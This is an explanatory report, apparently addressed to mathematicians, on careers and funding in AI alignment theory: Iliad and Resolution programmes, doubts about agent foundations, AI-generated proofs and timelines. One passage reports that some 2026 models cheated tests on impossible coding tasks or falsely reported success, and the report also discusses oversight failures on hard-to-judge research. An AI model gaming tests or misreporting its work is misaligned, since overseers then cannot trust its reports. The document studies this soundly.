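Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, has become the main way in for people who know mathematics but not the field. It began with a conference in the summer of 2024, soon after MIRI closed its team. The third ILIAD conference took place in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August 2026, and the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people. Tickets were free and some people could get help with travel, so people who were merely curious could explore the field without changing careers. Participants ran many of the sessions themselves, and agent foundations was one of several topics, along with singular learning theory and debate.

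The Iliad Intensive is a course, usually four weeks long, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. Students attend lectures, read papers, and work through exercises in mathematics and code. Iliad gives each of them $5,000 for travel and housing. In April 2026 the course had 20 one-day modules, and only one was called "Agent Foundations". It belonged to a group of five that also covered AIXI and other ideal agents, reinforcement learning, reward learning and world models. Even counting all five, only a quarter of the course was about the theory of agents. The rest covered neural networks, interpretability, safety guarantees and alignment in general.

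This breadth is probably good for students. A mathematician who arrives keen on Löb's theorem also sees singular learning theory and debate, where there are more jobs, before choosing a subject. But a single day is unlikely to prepare them for research in agent foundations.

Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for April. It looked mainly for a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, or equivalent knowledge. One prospective applicant had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser told them that this would probably have been enough in April, but that the standard might rise. The organisers wrote in *Announcing*, Iliad's notice of the autumn programmes, that they would select people by "estimated mathematical strength".

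The Iliad Fellowship is for research rather than teaching. Fellows work with a mentor on applied mathematics for alignment. The autumn cohort ran in London from 7 September to 4 December, and its fellows received $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad then added three more cohorts, which began in October, November and December, with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The October cohort lasts 11 weeks and the other two last 14, including an optional fortnight off. All the application deadlines have passed, and the last cohort finishes on 5 March 2027.

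Iliad explained the expansion by saying that timelines are short, so people should enter the field as soon as possible. That argument makes sense for alignment research that can affect the next few models. But if Gillen is right that agent foundations research will be of little use unless superintelligence is some way off, fellows who expect short timelines have a reason to choose another subject.

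More established researchers had a different option in late 2025. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* describes a six-week programme for people with a PhD, a postdoc or similar experience, which paid $6,000 to $15,000. Participants worked with a mentor on a research proposal and got help finding money for it afterwards. They could attend remotely and keep an academic job, so it was a low-risk way for a tenured mathematician to try the field, and a repeat would be worth watching for.

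The most important fact about these programmes is how many of Iliad's alumni will get research jobs, and it is too soon to know. The April students finished about seven months ago, and the autumn fellows finished this week.

### Money granted and money expected

Resolution's $160 million comes from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need (Resolution). By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round, across all causes, came to roughly $34 million. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

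The $108 million base alone would cover about five years of salaries for sixty staff at $346,000 each, or about $21 million a year. The money will run out sooner than that, because Resolution also has to pay for offices, benefits and a great deal of computing. Still, these jobs should last much longer than a ten-week contract. The grant announcement does not divide the money among research areas, so the agent-foundations team may be getting a small part of it.

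Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. It was a major funder of MIRI in 2020, and it pays for other parts of the field. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding alignment theory, many theorists would lose their jobs at once and compete for the same small grants.

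Resolution has promised to spend a small part of its base budget on good alignment research elsewhere and on services that the whole community shares. Its founders also say they will urge funders to support smaller organisations. That would help independent researchers, though it would leave them indirectly dependent on the same funder.

Government funding from the UK's Alignment Project and ARIA is not a steady source of salaries. The £30 million Alignment Project supported outside research, but several of the people who ran it have left for Resolution, and their successors may be less interested in theory. ARIA's money has reached beginners in agent foundations mainly through Dovetail's short fellowships.

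The much larger sums in the news are mostly promises. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be about $75 billion at that price, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion (Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But the founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value depends on the share price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

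The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, has already made large grants, but its biggest announcements of the autumn had nothing to do with alignment theory. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for life sciences data. In October, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). One of its three priority programmes, "AI Resilience", supports "practical technical solutions" to the risks of AI. An experimental safety project would fit that description more easily than a theory of logical uncertainty.

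Resolution hopes for money from both sources. Its founders chose not to work inside an AI company partly because, if they discover that alignment is very hard, they "might need to yell". That may be harder if their funders' wealth is in AI shares. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety and might gladly fund such a warning, but the founders will need other kinds of donors if they want their independence to be beyond doubt.

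### The gap in the middle

Beginners can now get funding to spend several months learning the field, and experienced theorists can earn more in it than most professors, but there is little for people in between. Resolution's founders wrote at the launch that they did not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. They acknowledged that this might harm young researchers' prospects, which they did not want, because a healthy field needs new people with new ideas. They asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like positions, but offered no such positions themselves.

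The harm could also come through a shortage of mentors. AFFINE already had too few in May, and Demski was one of them. If large organisations hire the people who could teach and ask them to do research full-time, the fellowships will have more money for students but fewer people to supervise them. MATS, a large AI safety training programme, lists a founder of Resolution as a mentor (MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*), but the mentoring is in starting organisations and building the field.

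Short fellowships alone cannot close the gap. An Iliad Fellowship lasts about as long as Dovetail's first fellows needed to get up to speed. Someone who took an Intensive and then a Fellowship would receive about $23,000 over four months and might finish just as their own research was starting. They would then have to find another short programme or compete for a grant with people who have longer track records.

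A mathematician with a PhD and several papers is in a better position than a recent graduate. In its advertisement, Resolution puts people who can take a well-defined project from start to finish at the first or second level, and many pure mathematicians can do that. Murfet's career shows that the move is possible. Agent foundations is a harder case because few of its problems are well defined, and a good record in an established subject is weaker evidence that someone can work in agent foundations without guidance. The surest way to provide better evidence is to write something on one of the team's problems before applying.

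Recent graduates' best hope at Resolution is the team's promise to take interns and juniors later. The federated structure should allow this even while the rest of the organisation hires only experienced people. Until then, a graduate who wants to work on agent foundations should have savings, another job or a PhD place to fall back on.

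## Whether the problems can be solved, and what AI proofs change

Long before MIRI closed its team, outsiders doubted that anyone could solve the problems of agent foundations, or that the solutions would apply to the AI that companies build. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) examined both doubts while considering a grant to MIRI. MIRI submitted five results it thought particularly good. Most of the reviewers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the results, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would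 have let it hire four to six more researchers.

One MIRI donor thought the comparison with a student was unfair, because much of the value lay in framing the problems, and a well-framed problem can have an easy solution.

In 2017, after spending about 100 hours on the agenda for the review, Daniel Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI. He then halved this to 10%, because he thought training AI to reason in ways people approve of might make the theory unnecessary. He still wanted someone to fund the work, since few others would and MIRI's researchers might be right.

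Events since then have mostly favoured the sceptics. Deep learning produced today's systems well within the 20 years, and training on human feedback became the main alignment technique. The funder still supported MIRI, however. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years. The funder now pays for Resolution, which includes several members of the old team. But Resolution supports many kinds of theory, so this funding does not show that the funder has changed its mind about agent foundations.

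### Problems that may be too hard or too vague

In mid-2026 a mathematician started a LessWrong discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, about what colleagues should do now that AI was proving their theorems. When someone asked which problems in agent foundations were still open, one commenter replied that many were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed.

The commenter's example of a hard subject was proofs about programs. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of almost any other question about what programs compute. Researchers make progress in such fields by finding special cases with more structure, but agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the start, as in the work on tiling.

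Researchers can look for more structure here too. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem about world models without examining any agent's code, assuming only that the agent succeeds at certain goals in a simple kind of world. But each convenient assumption can take the theorem further from real AI, and the commenter wanted problems that become tractable without losing all their relevance.

The commenter's example of vagueness was counterlogicals, which are questions about what would follow if a false statement of mathematics were true. For instance, 91 is 7 × 13, so what would 7 × 13 be if 91 were prime? It might be some other number, or it might still be 91 and "prime" would mean something else. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction, so every answer is correct. The same problem arises when a program that is certain to take the five-dollar bill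 evaluates what would happen if it took the ten. Its choice is a mathematical fact about its code, so the premise that it takes the ten is mathematically false. Before mathematicians can prove that a theory of counterlogicals is right, someone has to do the philosophical work of figuring out what properties it should have.

Logical induction is the best reply to this. Researchers had no agreed list of properties for the probabilities of mathematical claims either, but Garrabrant and his co-authors found that one requirement, that nobody can easily exploit the reasoner's bets, implied most of the properties they wanted. But that result is ten years old, and MIRI had hoped for many more. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* said that, of MIRI's three main challenges, designing reliable agents offered the most questions that were already tractable.

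In the same discussion, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher who had wanted AFFINE to run a longer programme, said he doesn't think anyone can feasibly point newcomers at the parts of alignment that matter. In his experience, people don't stay with a large unresolved question for years, and instead move to whatever is easier to see. He guessed that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving alignment, though he said he might be deluded.

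His view is hard to test, because anyone who holds it can dismiss progress as being on the wrong part of the problem. It is also more pessimistic than his support for the AFFINE programme suggests, since a year of study makes sense only if some people can learn what he has in mind. Nobody has funded that year, so it is not known how many people would learn it.

### Whether a theory of agents would apply to neural networks

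Dewey's main objection was that he had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He argued that if such descriptions were going to work for advanced AI, some should already work for simpler AI.

Nate Soares replied that an advanced AI would not have to be literally proven safe to be worth running. He hoped for something more like Bayesian probability, which helps engineers understand why their methods work. He also thought that early design choices could be very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose a simple way to mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

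*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) described this research as among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. David Manheim has also defended mathematical safety work, arguing that many experimental projects study problems that theorists identified years earlier. There is some evidence for this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant when discussing AI systems that improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, although it draws on that paper for a useful concept and not a theorem.

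Manheim also argues that methods good enough for roughly human-level AI may fail for superintelligence, so people will need better theory even if the current methods work for a decade or two. This is a good reason for society to support some theorists, but a weaker reason for any one person to become one, because it depends on having that decade or two.

His last argument was that mathematicians would not be as useful in machine learning, so the field loses little when they work on theory. That argument is weaker now. A mathematician who blogs as alkjash points out that language models can handle the matrix multiplication, which leaves people to choose the questions. Mathematicians can also find well-paid theoretical work on neural networks, which was much harder in 2016.

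The theorem on world models is a partial answer to Dewey, because it applies to any system that succeeds at enough long tasks, including a neural network. But nobody has yet used it to make a deployed system safer, which is the kind of example Dewey asked for.

### What AI can now prove

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction bizarre and completely new. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on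 ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own first.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise.

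People contributed very different amounts to these proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Expert judgement still helped with the hardest problem, but a theorist whose main skill is proving well-posed statements now competes with very capable AI.

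### Choosing the definitions

All these results answered questions that people had already stated precisely. Before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check about any such proof, including whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means (Torres). This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because everyone agrees on what it says and the Lean library already contained it. There is no such agreement about what it means for an agent to trust its successor, so an AI could produce a valid proof about "trust" that Lean accepts even though its assumptions already contain the conclusion.

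AI can invent mathematical ideas as well as prove theorems. The Unique Games proof needed a new kind of code, and AI came up with it. Other mathematicians have seen less invention from AI. In August Andreas Thom, whose earlier work an OpenAI result had built on, said that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof (The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*). AI can also propose questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had used Claude and GPT to write over 100 pages of open problems in mathematics for AI safety. Deciding which of these problems matter is harder, because there is no checker for that.

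Abram Demski is already working faster. In mid-2026 he reported that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him, and that he now felt he could keep making progress. But AFFINE's organisers expect a shortage of people who understand the problem to hold up useful work. They think AI will improve fastest where answers are easy to check, and that people will struggle to judge research they could not do themselves.

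Resolution's founders agree that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that machines do not yet have the judgement of the best researchers. But they plan to record how experts make such choices and use the data to improve the models' taste. A theorist who joins because people are still better at choosing definitions may therefore help the models catch up.

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, also helped to write the most detailed warning about this plan. In it, Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" if they can't. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train an AI to win their approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend not to notice. Mistakes may also be harder to catch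 because they look unlike human ones and because there may be far more research to review. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment people may discover them only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

These errors can occur without deliberate sabotage. Models from the spring of 2026 already showed worrying behavior. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports more hopeful results, but benchmarks or auditing tools can measure all ten of the failures it studied, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

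Proofs in agent foundations are precise, so errors will accumulate in the definitions and in claims about what a theorem implies for real AI. The need for people who are good at catching these errors is probably the strongest argument for training more of them. But beginners usually develop that judgement by proving small results. Santiago Cifuentes showed what a newcomer can do by taking a precise theorem and removing two of its assumptions. AI is now well suited to that sort of task, so an employer would learn less from a similar paper in 2027 about the person who wrote it.

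### Starting in January 2027

Dovetail's first fellows took about three months to get up to speed. At that pace, a mathematician who starts learning the field full-time in January 2027 could begin research in April and might have a first result by July. Benson-Tilsen thinks learning to approach the real problem takes years. If it takes three years, the same mathematician would begin research in January 2030.

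The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. MIRI's researchers gave a slower forecast in autumn 2023, when their median guess was that human-level general AI was nine years away. That guess predates all the proofs above and now looks cautious. The two forecasts concern slightly different abilities, but they give a rough idea of how much time there is for research.

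| | Three months to learn | Three years to learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the best AI researchers at the end of 2027 | nine months | none |
| Human-level AI in autumn 2032 | five and a half years | almost three years |

Research could continue after these dates. People may still need to judge what the machines propose, and anyone who had learned the subject by then could help. But nine months is very little time to become a better judge than Demski or Garrabrant. If the faster forecast is right, a newcomer's best chance of being useful is to work closely with someone like them, which few places offer. The slower forecast leaves time to learn the subject properly, provided someone funds it.

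A pause of the kind MIRI campaigns for would lengthen every entry in the table.

### Other uses for the same skills

The Alignment Research Center offers problems that are easier to state. Its work on explaining what neural networks compute has produced conjectures in complexity theory that researchers elsewhere may be able to settle (Resolution). AI is very good at settling such conjectures, so mathematicians at the center can quickly find out whether an idea works and move on to the next one, though they may have less left to prove themselves.

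Singular learning theory suits geometers, and Timaeus has applied it to networks with billions of parameters. Resolution's founders say the theory may identify the factors that control what a model learns, but not how to set them. For that they look to scalable oversight, which covers methods such as debate for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a gap in scalable oversight that should interest a probabilist. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten papers rest on the same assumption, it could be 20%. Real cases are harder because the errors can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated. Debate breaks a claim into deductive steps, and nobody has a satisfactory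 way to recombine probabilities that share hidden errors. Like agent foundations, this problem requires choosing the right definitions, but a solution would have an obvious use in deciding whether to release the next model.

Some mathematicians will prefer to work inside an AI company. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026, at the ceremony where he received the Fields Medal, that he would join OpenAI to work on safety (The Washington Post). A safety researcher there can expect better access to the strongest models than most outsiders have. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside partly because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental. The mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion worried that many colleagues were about to join AI companies without having heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction.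 To that mathematician, dissuading colleagues from joining seemed easier than recruiting them to alignment research, and about 20 people had already come to take the risk seriously through personal conversations.

That is one way for a mathematician to help slow AI development, and it requires no retraining. There is also technical work, such as finding a way to check that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model, which an agreement to pause would need. alkjash lists this among the problems that need more people.
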